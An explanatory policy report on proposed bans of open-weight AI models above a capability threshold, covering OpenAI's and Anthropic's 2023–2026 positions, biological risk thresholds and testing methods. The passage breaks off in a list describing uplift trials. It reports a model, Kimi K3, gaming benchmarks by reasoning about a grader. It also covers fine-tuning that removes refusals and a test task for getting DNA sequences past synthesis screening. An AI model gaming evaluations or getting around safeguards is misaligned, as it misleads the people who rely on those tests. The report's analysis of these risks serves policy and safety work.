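# Frontier developers and bans on open-weight AI models above a capability threshold

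## What would a ban on open-weight models above a capability threshold forbid?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learns in training, and they determine how it answers a question. The proposed ban would set a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability such as being able to coach a beginner through graduate-level biotechnology. Developers could not publish the weights of any model above the threshold, but they could still build the model and sell access to it.

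### Weights, and what "open" covers

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review by a large international group of experts. The result is a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file, the right software and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

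"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though people often use the two interchangeably. An open-source release, strictly defined, includes the weights, the code, and either the training data or enough information about it to study and rebuild the model, on terms that let anyone use, change and share it. Experts still disagree about exactly which parts the release must include. Most models called open-source don't meet the strict definition. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with a restrictive licence and without the training code. A user who has only the weights can't rebuild the model from scratch but can run and alter it, which is enough for both the benefits and the dangers at issue here.

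A closed model can be used only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. Some companies keep a model entirely to themselves, some offer a chatbot, and some let customers' own programs send requests to the model or even adjust it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, accepts that access is a spectrum but draws the important boundary where the public can download the weights.

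### What a host can do that a publisher cannot

A hypothetical American company has trained a model that tutors graduate students in biotechnology well. The model can explain why an experiment failed, correct a student's protocol and suggest what to try next. The company is choosing between two ways of offering it.

If the company hosts the tutor, every question passes through computers it controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for grading access to AI systems by risk, lists what a host can do: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update the safeguards and shut the model down. So the company might notice that one user's questions have moved from coursework to handling a dangerous virus. It can refuse to answer the next question and close the account. If the user got past its filters with a new trick, it can patch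 the filters for every user that afternoon.

Developers can also withdraw a model. In early June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to block non-Americans from its most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reported that screening users by nationality proved complicated, and that the company took both models offline for everyone.

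No publisher of weights could have done that. Once strangers have downloaded the tutor, each copy runs on a machine that the company cannot see. Websites that host models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, can delete the file, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a significant barrier for casual malicious users. It does not stop a determined person, who needs only one copy that somebody saved or posted elsewhere. The company can also publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a developer can open a closed model later, but nobody can close it again.

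Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter supporting open weights that carries the names of many technology companies, rejects a ban. It still acknowledges that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

A host's control is far from perfect. Tse and colleagues note that customers allowed to fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes override its protections, and thieves could steal a closed model's weights, though no case had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. But a host can still act on a problem it discovers in its own service, while a publisher of open weights can only warn people. A rule meant to keep a capability out of general circulation therefore has to take effect before the publisher uploads the weights.

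### Altering a model, and measuring what it adds

Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help. Some are part of the weights, because developers train a model to refuse certain requests. The host adds others: filters on questions and answers, identity checks, and staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Anyone who downloads published weights gets only the safeguards that were trained into them.

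Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A university could fine-tune the tutor on its own laboratory manuals, or improve the tutor's Portuguese. Someone else could fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can be enough. Users may even weaken the refusals by accident, with ordinary training data. Fine-tuning the largest models takes serious computing power and skill, so these researchers expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced groups. However, they add that one such group can post its altered version for everyone else to download.

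Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the tools they already had. Researchers measure it by giving one group the model and another a baseline, such as the internet without AI, and comparing the results. Evidence that students learn a lot from the tutor does not establish uplift, because passing a course is a different task from making a weapon, and the comparison group might do nearly as well with textbooks and a search engine.

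Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. An AI tutor could give large uplift over textbooks and still carry little marginal risk if another company had put an equally good tutor online the month before. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a series of releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk while the total grows substantially.

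### Five rules that people call a ban

People used the word "ban" for quite different ideas in the American debate of July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model. Shepard and Eastland's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* reports that technology executives warned against a broad crackdown in the same days that Senator Mark Warner called for mandatory safety testing of the most advanced models. A person can oppose a crackdown and favour testing without contradiction. Whether a model's weights reach the public depends on which rule is meant.

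| Rule | Whom it binds | When it applies | What stays lawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category ban | Publishers and distributors of open-weight models, or of those from one country | At publication or distribution, whatever the model can do | Closed models; under a country ban, open-weight models from elsewhere |
| Ban on use | Businesses or public bodies in the country that passes it | After publication, when an organisation buys or installs the model | Publication itself, and use by everyone else |
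| Capability-based restriction | Developers of models above the threshold | Before publication of the weights | Hosted access to the same model, and publication of weaker ones |
| Mandatory testing with power to block | Developers of sufficiently capable models, open or closed | Before release in any form | Every release that the tester clears |
| Testing without power to block | Developers whom the scheme covers, or who volunteer | Before release | Every release, whatever the result |

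A category ban applies regardless of what a model can do. A ban on all open-weight models would cover the tutor and even a harmless program for correcting spelling. A ban on only Chinese models would allow the tutor, because an American company built it, but forbid an identical one from Shanghai. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, relaying the New York Times, reported that the White House preferred a narrower approach, banning specific Chinese models rather than all of them. An American law of either sort would have little direct power over a developer in China, who could upload the file anyway. It would mostly bind American websites, cloud companies and users.

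A ban on use leaves the weights available to download. American officials were reportedly considering such a ban for companies that run Chinese open-weight models. By October 2026, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Washington was relying on measures that included procurement bans, which keep models out of government purchasing. If a ban on company use covered the tutor, a drug company would have to remove it from its systems, but a student could still download it at home, and so could someone planning an attack. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objected in a July 2026 post that the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

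Only the capability-based restriction is exactly a ban on open-weight models above a capability threshold. It binds the developer before the weights are released, and it applies because of what the model can do. *MAIAM* proposes that developers not release systems in the top tier of capability as open weights, while the lower tiers would keep the benefits of openness. The framework by Tse and colleagues is similar but voluntary. It sorts models into green, yellow and red zones, and a developer whose model lands in the red zone suspends or postpones publication until a new evaluation, so a restriction may amount to a delay.

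Whether a ban would stop the company from publishing the tutor's weights depends on how the law defines the threshold. A threshold based on helping novices reach the level of biology graduates would not automatically cover a model that teaches people who already have the degree. If the tutor does cross the threshold, the company could not publish the weights but could still run the tutor as a service. The law might also allow other forms of limited access. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A law could allow the tutor's developer to take the first two steps but not the third. It could also permit controlled downloads by approved universities, though each additional copy could leak.

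A capability threshold alone can also give odd results, because two equally capable models may deserve different treatment if a substitute for one of them is already available to everyone. Banning an open-weight tutor, for example, keeps very little from anyone if a rival has already published one just as good. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the trade-offs of withholding weights, calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule".

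Unlike the capability-based restriction, mandatory testing with power to block covers closed models too and leaves the decision to an examiner who looks at the particular release. The examiner might clear the hosted tutor and refuse the downloadable one, refuse both, or clear both because the company had kept the most hazardous material out of the training data. For a model that fails only as a download, the effect is the same as a ban on publishing its weights. Whether a testing proposal could have that effect depends on whether it includes the power to block. Amodei's post calls for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but does not specify what should happen to one that fails.

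Without that power, the company could hand over the tutor for testing, receive a worrying report and still publish the model the next day. The report might persuade the company to wait, or give health authorities time to prepare. The White House has a voluntary review of frontier models, the most capable of the day, but it might not cover the tutor. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's briefing for companies, cites reporting that the review's guidelines, which are not public, do not apply to open-weight models.

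### Free of charge and free to download

People on all sides describe open-weight models as "freely available", which can mean either that nobody pays to use a model or that anybody can download its weights. A company can offer one without the other. For example, it could put a tutoring model on a website at no charge to any student in the world and keep the weights on its own machines.

A downloadable model is seldom free to run. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes open-weight models as systems that people can use without paying for a company-controlled interface, but they still have to pay for computing power. Many users rent the model from a firm that runs it for them. Licences for open weights may also limit commercial use or forbid using the model to train a competitor, as Cooley explains. Such terms are hard to enforce against someone who has the file. *Beyond the Binary*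 (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) gives the example of Meta's models, which Chinese researchers allegedly put to military use although the licence prohibited it.

The dispute over a capability threshold is about letting people download a model's weights. Under a capability-based restriction, the company could keep the tutor's website free for everyone, but it could not post the weights for anyone to download, even for a fee.

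## What have frontier developers asked for?

None of the main federal proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026 would explicitly ban publishing the weights of models above a capability threshold. Both companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train models at or near the highest capability of the day, and both want Congress to regulate such models whether or not the public can download them. But they disagree on whether anyone should be able to stop a release, and for a developer that wants to publish weights, this matters more than what either company says about openness.

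### Positions before 2026

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing in testimony to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He wanted a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licences of developers that broke its safety standards. Such a scheme is close to mandatory testing with power to block, because developers would need permission first. Altman also said he did not want to slow down open-source projects or small companies working at a smaller scale.

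Amodei testified to the same subcommittee that July. He warned that within two or three years AI systems might be able to fill in the missing steps of a biological attack for people who lacked the expertise. He asked for a system of testing and auditing for new and more powerful models.

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on telecommunications policy, asked for comments on open-weight models. OpenAI said that the American AI industry should include both open-weight releases and hosted services, and that developers of highly capable models should assess them for catastrophic risks. Meta, which was publishing the weights of its Llama models, defended open release. In July the agency concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

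### Two federal frameworks, June 2026

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework that would build on the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It also called for strengthening CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, as the government's main institution for frontier safety. Outside evaluators would have a role, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a provision-by-provision reading, notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment.

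Eight days after OpenAI's document came out, Anthropic (2026) published its own plan, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*. It would apply to developers that build models requiring more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train, but only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

Those figures measure size and spending as proxies for danger. The rules would not cover a small company that cheaply trained a very capable biology model and posted it for anyone to download. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that lawmakers might add a threshold based on capabilities over time.

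Covered developers would test for biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make those dangers worse. They would publish results when they released a significantly more capable model, and a broader risk report at least every six months. They would also have to bring in an independent evaluator to review those reports.

Anthropic does not settle on one way to stop a dangerous model. It offers lawmakers a set of options, in which a government agency could act on any of these findings:

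- The developer had not completed or published the required evaluations and reports.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the work properly.
- The developer's or the evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models "as deployed", even with their active safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines or bar the developer from deploying more models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict access to models already in use. To prevent abuse of this power, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court first, or bar it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

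The framework never mentions open-weight models, and its remedies are better suited to hosted models. A company can restrict a hosted model the same day it is ordered to, but it can't restrict copies of a published model that others have downloaded. The agency would need to act before the developer releases the weights, yet one of its main grounds for action is a finding about models that the developer has already deployed.

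The security rules raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic wants covered developers to protect their weights from theft and to report when someone takes them without permission. Publishing weights gives everyone permission to take them, so lawmakers would have to decide whether these requirements still applied to a model intended for open release.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 made open weights central to the debate. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* described the Chinese model as approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Masnick (2026), in the Techdirt article *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, judged it not quite as good as those models.

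Reports followed that some US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 21 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on foreign developers for "theft", by which he meant distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. The claim was that K3 had been distilled from Anthropic's Fable 5. Masnick reports that several people he spoke to could not see how, because Fable 5 had been available so briefly. Anthropic had complained to a Senate committee in June about distillation, but its letter accused a different Chinese company, Alibaba.

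That same week, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The headline is stronger than the article's evidence, since Axios quotes neither company asking for a ban. It cites Amodei's argument that open-weight models are harder to keep safe, and OpenAI's warnings about distillation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework under which the United States could evaluate new models quickly. The company had not explained how open weights would fit into that framework.

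The industry letter in support of open weights came out on July 24. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it, while Axios and Masnick credit Nvidia. By early August it had 235 signatories, including Amazon and the Linux Foundation. The signatories argued that open weights are good for competition and safety research, and asked policymakers not to confuse distillation, a common way of improving models, with misappropriation.

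OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not sign at first. Their absence drew news coverage, and OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend of July 25 and 26. Anthropic did not sign, and it also stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched with 37 members that Monday, as The Next Web reported.

By signing, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI publicly opposed restricting open-weight models as a category, but their signatures don't show whether they would accept mandatory tests for the most capable ones. OpenAI, at least, saw no conflict between signing and supporting mandatory regulation, since it cited its signature in the September document where it asked for such regulation.

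Amodei answered on July 27 in an Anthropic post titled *Our position on open-weights models*. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and described two fears about models that have such capabilities.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than America's and use them for military domination or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the army and the security services. His second fear is that attackers will misuse models, or that models will not reliably follow their developers' intentions. He thinks open-weight models may well carry more of this risk than closed ones, because developers lose control of them.

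Amodei called for the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to pursue smugglers. He argues that Chinese companies cannot train models stronger than American ones without American chips. He also called for action against "industrial-scale" distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier even when they are short of chips.

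Only the third measure, mandatory safety testing, could directly govern publication. Amodei wants models tested before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks, whether they are open or closed and whichever country they come from. He welcomed industry proposals that would entirely exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He also said testing would have to be global to be effective, which means the Chinese government would have to agree to it. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China has its own interest in preventing them.

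This goes further than the June framework in one respect, because "all sufficiently capable models" would include those from developers that don't meet Anthropic's conditions on revenue or research spending. Moonshot, for example, could publish a model as capable as any in the world without meeting those conditions. But Moonshot is based in Beijing, and American law alone could not make it submit to a test.

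The following day, July 28, employees of the frontier companies published a separate petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including Amodei's and that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Axios wrote that Anthropic had "joined" the petition, but the signatures belong to individuals. The request concerns how fast companies develop AI, and a company could slow down while still releasing the weights of every model it finished.

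### OpenAI's call for national rules, September 2026

On September 9, OpenAI called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written by its chief global affairs officer. He wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. His proposals included common testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity protections, incident reporting, and shared measures of progress towards AI systems that improve themselves.

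Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He argued that the rules should bind only the few well-resourced laboratories that develop the most capable systems, and observed that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than capability. If that stays true, a law aimed at the frontier will rarely affect them. But in the same post he predicted that models from around the world, including open ones, will increasingly approach today's frontier. He did not explain what should happen when a laboratory covered by the law wants to publish the weights of such a model.

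It is also unclear whether OpenAI wants anyone to have the power to block a release. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests. But the only gate in OpenAI's post is one the company set for itself, an alignment evaluation that its model Astra had to undergo before wider internal use. The post does ask for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. An authority enforcing those standards might be able to prevent a release, but OpenAI doesn't name such an authority or describe its powers.

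Even so, OpenAI had moved towards stronger oversight during the summer. In July it endorsed a Massachusetts safety bill. According to Axios, the bill lacked the independent tests every six months that Anthropic's preferred version required. Anthropic's version would also have let the state attorney general sue companies that broke the rules. By September, Lehane was listing independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation among the measures OpenAI supported.

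### Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026

Anthropic later turned its June framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a company spokesperson said the bill would give the government the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models".

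According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's framework would cover developers that conduct very large training runs and have either high AI revenue or high research spending. These developers would test their models, publish safety plans and reports, and submit to regular review by outside evaluators. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could accept payment from the developer as long as it did not depend on the result.

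The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, notes that these levels of harm match California's AI laws.

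Only the Commerce Department could ask for an order, and a federal judge in Washington, D.C., would decide whether to grant it. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm that an order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. In comments collected in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, from the newsletter thezvi, he added that the department would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe.

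Neither CNA nor Baker Botts reports a separate provision for open weights, but the general provisions would still work differently for open-weight models. Suppose the company with the biotechnology tutor is large enough for the bill to cover and plans to publish the tutor's weights on Friday. On Monday, an evaluator finishes a review and concludes that the tutor could coach a novice through making a dangerous virus.

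Under a capability-based restriction, that finding alone would stop the upload. Under the draft bill, the evaluator would have to report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours if the risk was imminent. The department would then have until Friday to prepare a case and persuade a judge. The company could reply that nobody was known to be planning an attack, and that thousands of students were waiting for the tutor. This would be a good reply because the bill requires the risk to be imminent, and months might pass between a download and an attack.

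If the judge ruled a week later, the order could still shut down a hosted tutor, but it would be too late for weights that had already been published. The order could come even later, since CNA describes the outside evaluations as periodic and reports no duty to wait for one before each release.

Safety advocates attacked the draft for making models too hard to stop. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still prefer a narrow shutdown power because they didn't trust the president to use a broad one fairly. Anthropic had grounds for that concern. After a dispute over how serious a security vulnerability was, the government's June order kept the company's best models offline for nearly three weeks.

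Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill in a statement quoted at length in the thezvi newsletter's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the bill aims to let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. He agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and said it was probably time to revisit the harm levels. He also said the bill would leave the government's other national security powers and export controls in place. That seems to conflict with CNA's report that the text forbids any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model.

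Cimino promised to revise the provisions that override state law, and wants them to make clearer that states could still regulate a developer's "capacity to shut down a model". He did not say whether this means every copy of a model or only the copies the developer holds. If a state required developers to be able to shut down every copy, no developer could comply after publishing the weights, whereas a requirement limited to the developer's own copies would still allow publication.

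The proposals differ most in who could stop a release:

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Nearest kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | A licensing agency | Mandatory testing with power to block |
| OpenAI, blueprint, June 2026 | Nobody, on the strength of the evaluation alone | Testing without power to block |
| Anthropic, framework, June 2026 | An agency, possibly only through a court | Mandatory testing, with power to block as an option |
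| Industry letter, signed by Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, July 2026 | Nobody; the letter proposes no such power | None; opposes a category ban |
| Anthropic, Amodei's post, July 2026 | Not stated | Mandatory testing, power to block unclear |
| Lehane, for OpenAI, September 2026 | Not stated | Mandatory testing, power to block unclear |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Mandatory testing with a narrow power to block |

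### Do Anthropic's demands amount to a ban?

Masnick wrote in the headline of his July 29 Techdirt article that Anthropic says it opposes a ban on open-weight models, but "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." Amodei had already written in his post that a blanket ban is not the right remedy and that Anthropic has not asked for one. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also concluded that Anthropic had not called for a ban and wanted something narrower. Whether Masnick's accusation is fair depends on which of Amodei's three demands it refers to.

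Chip controls would make it harder for Chinese companies to train powerful models. The leading Chinese models tend to be open-weight, so the public would probably have fewer strong models to download. Amodei counts this as a benefit because attackers might misuse models that are beyond the reach of American law. But the controls would also hinder closed Chinese models, and a developer in California or Paris could still publish weights, so it is a stretch to call the controls a ban on open weights.

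The accusation is stronger on distillation. Masnick considers it a form of learning, much like reading, and thinks penalizing it would damage American AI development. Amodei objects to distillation on an industrial scale but does not specify where that begins. Axios reports a fear among advocates of open models that a law treating distillation as theft could in practice restrict open-weight models, even those built independently.

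How far this fear is justified would depend on the details of the law. Text written by AI models is all over the internet, so a university that trained a model on web pages might be unable to prove that none of its training data came from Claude. A law that required such proof could deter many developers from publishing, while one that punished only companies that used false accounts to collect millions of answers would not affect most of them.

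Mandatory testing could become a ban on publishing the most dangerous models, even if the law never mentioned open weights. If a model could help a novice make a virus, a tester could reasonably approve the hosted version, because the host adds safeguards, but reject the downloadable one.

Anthropic's framework points towards this result because it assesses a model's risk as deployed, including the effect of its active safeguards. Cimino's phrase about dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards points the same way. If no developer can make safeguards last after a model's weights are published, every model above some level of danger will fail testing for open release. If the tester can also block releases, the law would restrict open-weight models by capability without explicitly saying so.

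Amodei wrote that whether open models pose more risk, and whether developers can reduce that risk, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". He pointed to research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that may make open-weight models safer. If such a method works, an open-weight model trained with it could pass the same test as a closed one.

So Masnick's "everything" is too broad. A rule of this kind would not affect less capable models, and Lehane says most open models do not compete at the frontier anyway. But Anthropic's testing demand could effectively ban a model as dangerous as the tutor might be, even though Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban.

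The draft bill is weak evidence for the accusation because its power to block releases is so narrow. Hashim argues that it could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The company could most likely publish the tutor's weights despite the evaluator's warning, unless the Commerce Department could convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent.

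## Where would the line be drawn, and how would it be measured?

A capability-based restriction needs a line that a tester can apply before a developer uploads the weights. Lawmakers could base it on training compute, scores in knowledge tests, measured uplift, or an informal description such as "can teach graduate-level biotechnology". Each would restrict a different set of models. The companies' own thresholds mostly describe uplift, and Anthropic admits it has trouble telling whether a model has crossed its lower threshold.

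### Candidate lines

Training compute is the easiest measure to check, which is why several laws already use it. A developer can estimate it by multiplying the number of weights active at a time by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six, the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight and token. Beam, an open-weight model that the American company Reflection published in 2026, has 23.4 billion active weights, and its first stage of training used 23.8 trillion tokens (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). That stage therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the 10^25 in Anthropic's June framework.

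The total is less certain than that because Reflection later trained Beam on over 100 million of its own attempts at tasks, adjusting the weights according to how well it did. Whether this takes Beam past 10^25 depends on how long the attempts were and whether the rule counts the computation used to produce them.

Compute is also a poor measure of what a model can do in biology. Reflection tested Beam and 12 other open-weight models on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 text questions about laboratory work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons. Beam scored highest, at 61%. A compute rule might therefore exempt the model that did best on this test but cover a much larger one that can do little except write software.

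A rule based on test scores would at least cover the right subject, but somebody would have to choose the cutoff. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the pathogen test, reports that a score of 31% beats the median expert on questions from their own field. All 13 models beat that, with scores from 48.3% up, including gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI published in 2025. A cutoff at expert level would therefore have blocked all of them. A cutoff of 60.5% would have blocked Beam and GLM-5.2 (60.7%) but allowed Kimi K3 and two others at 60%, even though a single question is worth a whole percentage point, more than the gap between 60% and 60.7%.

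Uplift is closer to what lawmakers care about because it concerns what people can do with the model, but it is slow and expensive to measure.

The informal line, "can teach graduate-level biotechnology", is easy to understand, and researchers have tried to measure something like it. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, defines expert-level instruction as comparable to that of an educator with a PhD and experience teaching non-experts. The study found instruction of that quality in all four CBRN fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) but confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. A ban on models that can teach at this level would therefore cover some that had not measurably helped anyone plan a biological attack.

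### The companies' thresholds

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the biological thresholds of three frontier developers as they stood in July 2026. The main phrases are these:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help is for | How much help or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | To "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly help"; "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
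| OpenAI, High | "'novice' actors" | To create "known biological or chemical threats" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "low to medium resourced actors" | Unspecified "reference scenarios" | "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | To "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons | "Significantly help"; damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 |
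| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | To develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle | No amount stated |

The three lower thresholds, CB-1, High and uplift level 1, describe roughly the same danger. Anterola and colleagues think a common standard is more feasible at this level than at the upper one, where Google DeepMind has no equivalent threshold and OpenAI has not published tests that put its Critical definition into practice. But even at the lower level, a model could meet one definition and not another.

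OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots. A new model could therefore reach High even if an equally capable one had been online for a year. Reflection compares its models with other open-weight models, and it rated Beam's biological risk "Limited" partly because similar models were already available. Even if both companies agreed on what Beam can do, it could be High by OpenAI's definition and Limited by Reflection's.

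Anthropic's wording includes deploying a weapon, while OpenAI's lower threshold stops at creating one. Google DeepMind's depends on expected harm, which also varies with how many people would try an attack and how they could get the model. Anterola and colleagues write this out as:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They then multiply the result by a factor for the form of release. A publicly available hosted model counts as 1, a restricted one as less, and open weights can count as more. On this approach, too, the biotechnology tutor might pass as a hosted service but fail if its weights were released. The factors they use for cyberattacks are their own rough estimates, and they give no figures for the number of biological attacks or the harm each would do. Nobody has the numbers a legislature would need if it copied Google DeepMind's wording.

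Anthropic has acknowledged that its own thresholds are vague. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (a report on the model's tests) said of CB-1 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". It also conceded that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" give significant help to people working on novel weapons, and so would cross CB-2 if the threshold were read literally. Anthropic thinks that reading misses the risk it had in mind, and concluded that Opus 4.7 did not cross CB-2. It expects to revise the wording.

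A company can interpret its own policy by its purpose, but that reading would be much harder to defend if the policy were law. If Congress copied CB-2 into a statute, a developer could argue in court for years about what "significantly" means, and a regulator who read the words literally could block most strong models.

### How a tester reaches a verdict

Before running a test, a tester has to define what would count as crossing the line by choosing the kind of attacker, the weapon, the steps of the attack and what the attacker could do without the model. Testers differ in the attacker's background they choose. Anthropic uses "basic technical backgrounds" to mean something like an undergraduate science or engineering degree. For their biological scenarios, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a biology degree. Reflection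 recruited people from outside science. The same model might help one of these groups a great deal and another hardly at all.

**Question sets** come first because they cost little to run. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions about laboratory methods and fixing failed experiments, and 107 of them are text-only. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. Virologists scored 21.1% on the text-only questions.

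A high score can exaggerate the danger, because a model that answers questions about an experiment may not be able to get a beginner through one, and may also be good at taking tests. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, a report on ordinary biology benchmarks by the company LatchBio, found that Kimi K3 kept reasoning about a "grader", sometimes where none existed, and spent much of its effort guessing what the question writer wanted. A low score can understate the danger, because the text questions don't test what a model could learn from a photograph of a failed culture, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer even if the model knows the right one.

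Models now do so well on some older question sets, such as OpenAI's long-form questions about planning a biological attack, that the results no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a more dangerous one.

**Agent tasks** require the model to carry out a series of steps with software. RAND tested whether models could choose suitable biological design tools and operate two of them. Reflection used two tasks from another SecureBio benchmark: designing DNA fragments that a laboratory could join together, and getting a sequence past the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous DNA.

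Beam averaged 27.9% on the screening task, or 51.6% when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence. The average may understate the risk because an attacker can keep trying, although a novice might not recognise which attempt was best. But both figures may overstate the risk. Nobody ordered any DNA, the task had only ten sequences, and a jury of three AI models did the scoring. A real supplier might have rejected designs that the jury scored highly.

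**Uplift trials** test people rather than the model alone. Gupta and colleagues set theirs up as follows:

1. They gave each participant an imaginary attacker's background, a weapon and a target, and asked for a plan covering the remaining steps.
2. One group planned with a search engine on the first day and then revised its plans with the model on the second.
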